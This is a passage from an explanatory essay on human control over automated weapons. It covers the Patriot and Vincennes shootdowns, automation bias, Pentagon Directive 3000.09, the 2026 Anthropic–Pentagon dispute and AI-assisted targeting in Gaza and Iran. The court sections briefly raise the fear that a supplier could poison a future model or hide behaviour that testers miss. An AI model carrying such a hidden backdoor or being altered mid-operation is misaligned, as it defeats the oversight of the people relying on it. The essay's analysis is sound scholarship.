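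Central Command gave a different account, which The Washington Post summarised in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery did too. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, their public summary did not say how.

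The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's account, the Army had added a human check that worked as a trigger, and the officer using it either didn't know this or forgot. Central Command's account is that three groups of people checked the target and all misidentified it.

Three checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each station would mistake a particular aircraft for a missile once in a hundred times. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong once in a million. If they used the same software and suffered the same interference, all three might be wrong almost once in a hundred.

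An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any punishment.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot performed very well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions definitely succeeded and the ninth probably did. These missiles killed no one in the coalition.

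Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even at this low error rate, two of the eleven American engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only how rarely the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

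The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic procedures because they suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the crews faced a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to make that possible.

### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had made the opposite kind of mistake. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and weapons. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and all 290 people aboard died.

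Bode and Watts reconstruct the decision in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had then given captains more freedom to shoot first. The airliner did not answer the Vincennes's warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening on those channels. Rogers's crew then told him that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. But it was climbing, and Aegis showed this correctly.

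The mistake apparently began when Aegis automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131. The number 4474 passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. A senior officer could have caught the error by checking the display, but did not.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter, and his specialists recognised its civilian signal at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. So people could judge the aircraft correctly from this data, though the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not in the gun battle.

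The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the crew's mistakes. Some writers call this "under-trust", meaning that people ignored correct information from a machine. Bode and Watts instead blame the difficulty of operating a complicated system under pressure. Their explanation fits better, because the crew do not seem to have looked at the correct altitude and rejected it. Rogers had the authority to decide, several minutes to do so and correct data on board, but he lacked meaningful control because he did not know what he was shooting at.

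### Automation bias in experiments

Hawley attributes much of the Patriot crews' behaviour to automation bias. People with this bias watch less carefully because they expect the machine to detect any problem, and they follow its recommendations without looking for evidence against them. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the accidents, described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

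It takes experiments to show how common automation bias is, because accident investigations leave out the cases where trusting the machine turned out well. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

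This suggests that a short course could make operators worse by giving them confidence without understanding. But the result comes from a survey of the public, and it reflects attitudes to AI as it was a few years ago.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested trained professionals, though in medicine. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases where the advice was wrong. The trial was small and used written cases, which differ from combat. Still, the wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had taken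 the course, had more time than a Patriot crew and had no reason to fear for their lives.

Automation bias explains only part of what happened to the Tornado. Even a sceptical crew would have seen a missile symbol, no IFF reply and a track heading towards them. To act on their doubts, they would have needed another source of information, or permission to wait.

### A standard nobody debated

Bode and Watts wanted to know whether such problems were limited to a few weapons. They catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 countries: 11 short-range systems that protect ships and bases, 11 that defend larger areas, and 6 for ballistic missiles. They used manufacturers' brochures, government publications, news reports and existing databases to record what each system did automatically and how this had changed with upgrades. Where possible, they also noted how fast it could react and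 how many targets it could handle at once. Then they studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly jets.

Many of the short-range systems could fire about six seconds after detecting a target. The Russian S-400 needed nine or ten seconds and could reportedly engage 36 targets at once. As armies automated more tasks, operators went from directing the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts argue that operators in this role need to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around them, and be able to question its output, but they found that operators often could do none of these.

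They conclude that decades of such practice had created a norm, an understanding of what counts as appropriate, before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons. Armies had bought and used the weapons, and others had come to regard this as normal, though no government had announced that a few seconds of supervision was enough. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty, wrote that the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control. It reasoned that they fire at munitions, in fairly controlled surroundings, and that a person has a chance to intervene.

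Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says officials consider such requirements met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The catalogue is better evidence about what the weapons can do than about how armies use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that much of the information is secret, that manufacturers may exaggerate, and that rules of engagement are rarely public. They also chose their four case studies because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often control fails. It is uncertain how much the crews left to the machine in two of them, the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020. The evidence on Patriot is much stronger because official inquiries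 examined the training, the software and the decisions.

### How control slipped away

The Army shortened Patriot training, used a profile covering every anti-radiation missile in the world, and sent a battery to war ahead of its communications equipment. The speed of ballistic missiles does not explain these decisions, so Patriot's history is not simply a case of technological determinism, in which faster missiles forced people to step aside. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of running Patriot automatically. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

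After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. People therefore regained control within days, using the same equipment. This weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, because permission would often have come too late to stop one, but luckily no more arrived.

Yet nobody had deliberately chosen the standard of control that existed in 2003. Engineers reused Safeguard's software because it was available, commanders turned on the automatic mode to deal with Scuds, and trainers assumed that automation would make the job easier. Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation "by degrees", and each step made the next one look smaller. By the time the crews reached Kuwait, they lacked the skills and information to choose a different kind of control. The people who could have chosen differently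 had made their decisions years before, usually with other problems in mind.

This is the kind of unintended consequence that Bimber distinguished from determinism. Governments can do something about it, but only if somebody is responsible for examining the whole sequence.

### When a slower check costs lives

Hawley does not want to abolish automatic air defence. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that tries to approve each shot will be overwhelmed, and people will die because the crew trusted the machine too little.

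A calculation with invented figures can weigh the three deaths in the two Patriot accidents against this danger. Suppose a slower human check would have prevented half of those deaths, or 1.5 on average, and each missile that got through would have killed ten people. The nine missiles could then have killed 90 people, so the check would have caused more deaths than it prevented if the delay had made crews miss more than one missile in sixty.

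If the two jets had been an airliner carrying 290 people, a check with an even chance of preventing the attack would have saved 145 lives on average, more than all nine missiles could have killed. So the argument for speed depends heavily on what other aircraft are in the area.

Better training and displays can also restore some human judgement without adding much delay. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After 2003, the Army increased supervision of Patriot's firing decisions, included false alarms in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

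These reforms may not have worked well. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. He thinks high reliability is possible, because air traffic controllers and nuclear submarine crews achieve it, but only in organisations that expect surprises and keep experienced people in place. The Navy still makes mistakes too. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely. The accident does not by itself show that automation was to blame.

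### Beyond ships and bases

Governments often treat defensive systems as a special case, and American policy exempts some of them from extra review. There is good reason to do this when a missile is seconds away, almost everything that fits the target profile is hostile, and hesitation could kill the people the weapon protects. A ship under missile attack on the open sea meets all these conditions.

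Being defensive is not enough on its own. Patriot was defending troops when it hit the Tornado, and Rogers believed he was defending his ship. But the Patriot crews were working among thousands of friendly flights, and the Vincennes was so close to an airport that its long-range radar could not give the crew the extra time it was designed to provide. Patriot's job has also become harder. CSIS's *Patriot* lists aircraft, cruise missiles, loitering munitions and ballistic missiles among the targets of newer versions, and 18 countries now use the system. A battery watching for all these targets has more ways to misidentify what it detects.

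The case is weaker still for weapons that search for targets. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that some loitering munitions already use AI to recognise targets. Operators usually approve their attacks, but the munitions seem capable of striking without approval. Over the kind of farmland in the earlier example, such a munition can usually circle while someone takes another look. A minute's delay may let a troop carrier escape, which can matter a great deal in a battle. But it doesn't endanger a ship's crew, as a delay in stopping an incoming missile would, and it may save the driver of a tractor mistaken for a troop carrier.

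## The United States: "appropriate human judgment" and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense, lets the armed forces develop and use such weapons but requires senior officials to review many of them first. Designers must make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The department kept that phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic, a supplier, insisted on a stricter limit and refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare". The government responded by barring the company from federal work.

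### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does, and includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, like a missile that homes in on a tank the gunner picked. The directive covers both kinds but excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by wire or laser, cyber weapons, and systems that are not weapons. It therefore generally doesn't cover software that only proposes targets to a headquarters.

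Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive is also a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called the 2023 version of the directive the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) instead called it "a clarification, not a major change", and a comparison with the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) mostly supports that description. The new text added the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, and exempted a few more defensive systems from senior review. Its definition of an autonomous weapon refers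 to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". The Arms Control Association noted that neither version explains which levels of human judgment are appropriate.

### One munition's path to the battlefield

Suppose the US Army wants the loitering munition from the earlier example, which searches farmland for armoured vehicles. The first step is to classify it. If an operator picks a vehicle on the video and the munition only follows it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. To count as semi-autonomous, it must also not start attacking vehicles that no operator selected if the enemy jams the link. The Army wants a munition that keeps hunting without a link, so this one is autonomous.

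The Army then checks whether the munition is exempt from senior review. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they select only objects, not people, as targets. The 2023 version extends this exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles on operations. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers. A battery guarding a base against missiles would probably be exempt, though the directive's rules on testing and training would still apply. None of these exemptions covers the munition, because it goes out to search for targets.

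Three officials must therefore approve it before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it limits the consequences of a failure, and that the Army has a proper plan for testing. Lawyers also do a preliminary review.

The tests have to be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Besides tanks, the Army would need to include decoys, camouflage and, if it means to use the munition over farmland, tractors. The munition must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask an operator for further input, though it can only stop if the link is jammed.

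The Army needs a second approval before it can field the munition. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the approving officials, who look at test results, training and a full legal review. Using the munition later against lorries in a city would probably require both approvals again, because the target and surroundings would have changed.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". One person can therefore remove most of the procedure in wartime, when commanders will press hardest for the weapon.

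No step sets a maximum search area, flight time or error rate. If the munition attacked the wrong vehicle 0.4 times per search, as in the earlier calculation, the officials could still approve it, as long as the lawyers thought armies could use it lawfully. The procedure establishes who is responsible for a weapon much more clearly than how well the weapon must perform. It requires those people to account for the weapon early, before factories and budgets depend on it.

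### Judgment without control

American officials object to "control" partly because it suggests that a person directs the weapon throughout the attack. Many homing missiles cannot be steered after launch, and hardly anyone considers them unacceptable for that reason. The officials also argue that a person can control a weapon while exercising very little judgment. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States described an operator who can control every part of a weapon but approves its suggestions by reflex. A commander who studies an area, sets limits and launches a weapon that nobody can recall may exercise much more judgment than that operator.

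This is a serious argument, and it fits what happened to the Patriot crews, who had a button to press but little opportunity to exercise judgment. An approval given in two seconds does not involve judgment. The paper also defended the word "appropriate", because the right amount of human involvement differs between a ship under missile attack and a planned strike on a building.

The difference between "judgment" and "control" matters in practice once the munition is in the air. Under Article 36's standard, someone would have to consider each attack separately. The American standard applies to "the use of force", so a commander can satisfy it with one careful decision before a two-hour search. If a school bus enters the area after an hour, the commander has still met the standard, even though nobody is in a position to reconsider the attack.

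The wording is also weak because it requires designers to *allow* people to exercise judgment, and a design can do that even when training and staffing leave those people unable to. Patriot let its operators stop a launch, so a reviewer could have decided it met the standard. The directive partly addresses this by requiring training, clear displays and "appropriate care" from users. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that human judgment is essential for obeying the law of war, but criticised the department for missing the chance to clarify the phrase.

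The Pentagon could define "appropriate human judgment" without requiring a person to approve every shot. It could list what a commander must know before launch and how old that information may be. It has preferred to leave this to the people reviewing each weapon, which allows them flexibility but means outsiders can check almost nothing.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11). It required the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and, because AI was changing so fast, to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but as of 5 December 2026 the Pentagon had published no new version. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest available for comparison.

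The case for revising the Pentagon's definitions is partly sound, because a general-purpose model that can plan a mission and direct several drones is harder to classify than a missile with a seeker. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions without replacing them.

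Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing, or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Congress has otherwise mainly asked for information. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but neither sets a standard of human judgment.

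Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to use the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set deadlines for the new command two months after Hegseth proposed it. A command with its own staff and budget will have an interest in what the revised directive allows. A revision that preserves the reviews would be easier to write before that interest becomes entrenched.

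### Anthropic's two limits

Claude is a large language model, a general-purpose AI system that writes, analyses documents and carries out tasks when connected to other software. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote the fullest account of the dispute, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and found most of the facts undisputed.

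Anthropic had always attached conditions to military use. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce its terms. Despite Anthropic's conditions, the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

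In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy required similar language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two.

No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change its own directive. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses therefore accepts autonomous weapons on whatever terms the department sets later.

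Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake might be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's expertise in running its operations. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought AI made possible a kind that existing law was not written to address. Reliability was not Anthropic's only reason for the limits, since it also said that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values".

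### From ultimatum to "supply-chain risk"

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential to the armed forces even though the first threat treated it as a danger to them.

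On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying he could not do so "in good conscience". He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later admitted that this ban had no basis in statute. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

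Its justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had led the negotiations. Under the directive, the under secretary is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

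On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin considered the older law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

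Lin found that Anthropic could not do what Michael feared, because it cannot reach, alter or shut down a version of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The government did not dispute this, and by then its lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, but Lin concluded that officials distrusted it mainly because it had criticised them in public. She held that they had retaliated against protected speech and punished the company without giving it a chance to respond.

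Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, such as explaining to Congress what milder measures he had considered. But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The ruling protected Anthropic from being punished in this way without requiring the Pentagon to accept its terms.

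The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases. In April the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. The wording of the law may help explain why the result was different, since it covers manipulation by "any person" and does not require an adversary.

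On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a risk covered by the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that he considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the Secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented.

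On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, despite Lin's ruling on the other one.

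### Who should decide what a model may do?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but cannot remove Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April order that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", Fox News reported. If the makers of engines, radios and maps could each forbid certain missions, an elected government might be unable to carry out a lawful policy. The December offer of exceptions by telephone illustrates this risk, because a commander might need an answer within minutes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument moderately. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

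However, Anthropic had offered to leave, and declining to sell something for a particular purpose is different from commanding an army. The Pentagon could have bought another model, built its own or negotiated different terms. The democratic argument supports all of these options, but it is a much weaker reason to punish a company for refusing or to force it to supply a weapon it thinks is unsafe. Elected governments also work within limits they did not choose, including whether people and firms are willing to work for them.

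The security argument is harder to judge. Lin's findings rule out Anthropic switching Claude off in the middle of a battle, but they leave some doubt about future versions, because testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss behaviour that a developer has hidden well. That is true of every supplier's model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on its motives. The government produced no evidence that the company had planned any sabotage, and a company that wanted to interfere secretly would have done better to sign the contract than to dispute it in public.

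At the May hearing, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their concern supports Anthropic's caution about the weapon as well as caution about the supplier. If experts cannot predict a model's behavior well enough to trust its supplier, commanders will struggle to predict which vehicle it will attack. Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy, which is close to what Amodei said he could not yet offer.

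Reliability is a technical matter, and the developer often knows most about how its model fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and the alternatives. Deciding how many failures to accept for a military advantage takes both kinds of knowledge and is ultimately political. Amodei's argument may also stop applying, since he spoke of "today's technology" and AI has improved a great deal since February. If tests eventually showed that a model met the directive's requirements, Anthropic would have to defend its refusal on moral grounds or drop it. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain, because better models make such surveillance easier.

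### A refusal with substitutes

The technology did not require this outcome. Anthropic's leaders chose to refuse, which they estimated could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Hegseth chose to demand permission for all lawful uses after his department had worked under the restrictions for about two years. He then chose the designation when he could have changed supplier. Michael's email suggests that a compromise was close.

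A determinist would reply that the refusal changed very little, because if one company declines to sell, another will. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the agreement included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how strong this reply is. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model, and each has a 70 per cent chance of refusing to let it run autonomous weapons. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the Pentagon has about a five in six chance of finding a supplier. If fear of losing government business cuts each company's chance of refusing to 30 per cent, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 0.24 per cent.

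Companies are influenced by what happens to other companies, and their employees talk to each other. Thirty-eight people working on AI at major companies supported Anthropic in the California case, warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks. A shared standard among suppliers would make refusal more effective, as a treaty would for states, but any supplier could profit by breaking it.

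The 70 and the 30 in the example also depend on policy. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. This rule makes refusal expensive for a supplier, and so makes it look futile. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes further terms aimed at suppliers that disable, degrade or materially modify a system. Those terms are reasonable, since a commander needs to know that a tool will not change overnight. After the appeals ruling, CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer tell what might count as a supply-chain risk.

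A supplier's limit was never a strong form of human control. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon respected it, and a contract with one company does not bind the next. The limit was useful partly because the people who had built and tested the model were also telling the Pentagon where it was likely to fail. The next company with doubts about its model may keep them to itself, and the officials who review a weapon built on that model would then have to find the problem on their own.

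## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: a human approves, but who decides?

Most definitions of autonomous weapons leave out AI decision-support systems, because a person approves each strike the software proposes. Israeli officers say their army used one to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the United States used another in the bombing of Iran in 2026. In both wars, officials answered critics by pointing to the people who approve the strikes. How much those people decide depends on what they can see, how much time they have, and what their commanders will tolerate.

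### Twenty seconds a person

In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's supposed characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The army knew that the system was only about 90 per cent accurate. Early in the war, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer said that humans often served only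 as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

Checking a target's sex misses most of the likely mistakes. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list were not militants, and the check would remove only the women among them.

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish the list in less than three working days. Twenty-minute reviews would take about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for fifty officers. An army at war could probably find fifty officers, so a shortage of staff does not by itself explain such short reviews.

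The calculation shows how little human attention it takes to approve a very long list, but not how many people the army killed, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. The 20-second figure is also one officer's description of his own habit, and colleagues may have done other checks before or after his.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" and said its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", according to The Washington Times (2024). In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military's rules say analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But in November 2023 the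 military had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database can produce a score and officers can still skip an examination that their rules require. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, judged that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. It also cautioned that outsiders could not fully test the claims about Lavender unless the military opened its systems to them.

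### What the software does not set

Someone has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 95 per cent are militants, and another 27,000 score between 75 and 90, of whom 88 per cent are militants. A commander who sets the cut-off at 90 gets a list of 10,000 names, 500 of them wrong. If the commander lowers the cut-off to 75, the same software produces 37,000 names, 3,740 of them wrong.

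Commanders also decide how many civilians they are willing to kill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) recounted that, according to Abraham's sources, the army tolerated 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. This limit can affect the death toll far more than the error rate does. In attacks on 100 operatives, a limit of 15 would allow 1,500 civilian deaths, while a limit of one would allow 100. If ten of the 100 targets were misidentified, that would add ten wrongful deaths to either total.

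Quotas also limit how long reviewers can spend on each target. Ten reviewers working eight hours have 48 minutes per target if their commander wants a hundred targets a day, and less than five minutes if he wants a thousand. Software makes the larger quota possible by supplying enough names, but the commander decides whether to impose it.

A 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S." describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, in a passage that Progressive Hub reprinted. Abraham identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Anyone who sees approval as a bottleneck will count a 20-second review as an improvement. This fits Bimber's normative sense of determinism.

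### Maven and the war on Iran

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven now generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage.

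Officials have openly described much of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds, and promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any system. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a commander could use one system to identify a target, choose how to attack it and launch the attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports Stanley's remarks and the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

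Press reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of the dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use. These accounts could all be true if Maven produces the targets and Claude helps officers search and sort them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also added Grok, a rival model, to Maven, so the question no longer concerns only one company.

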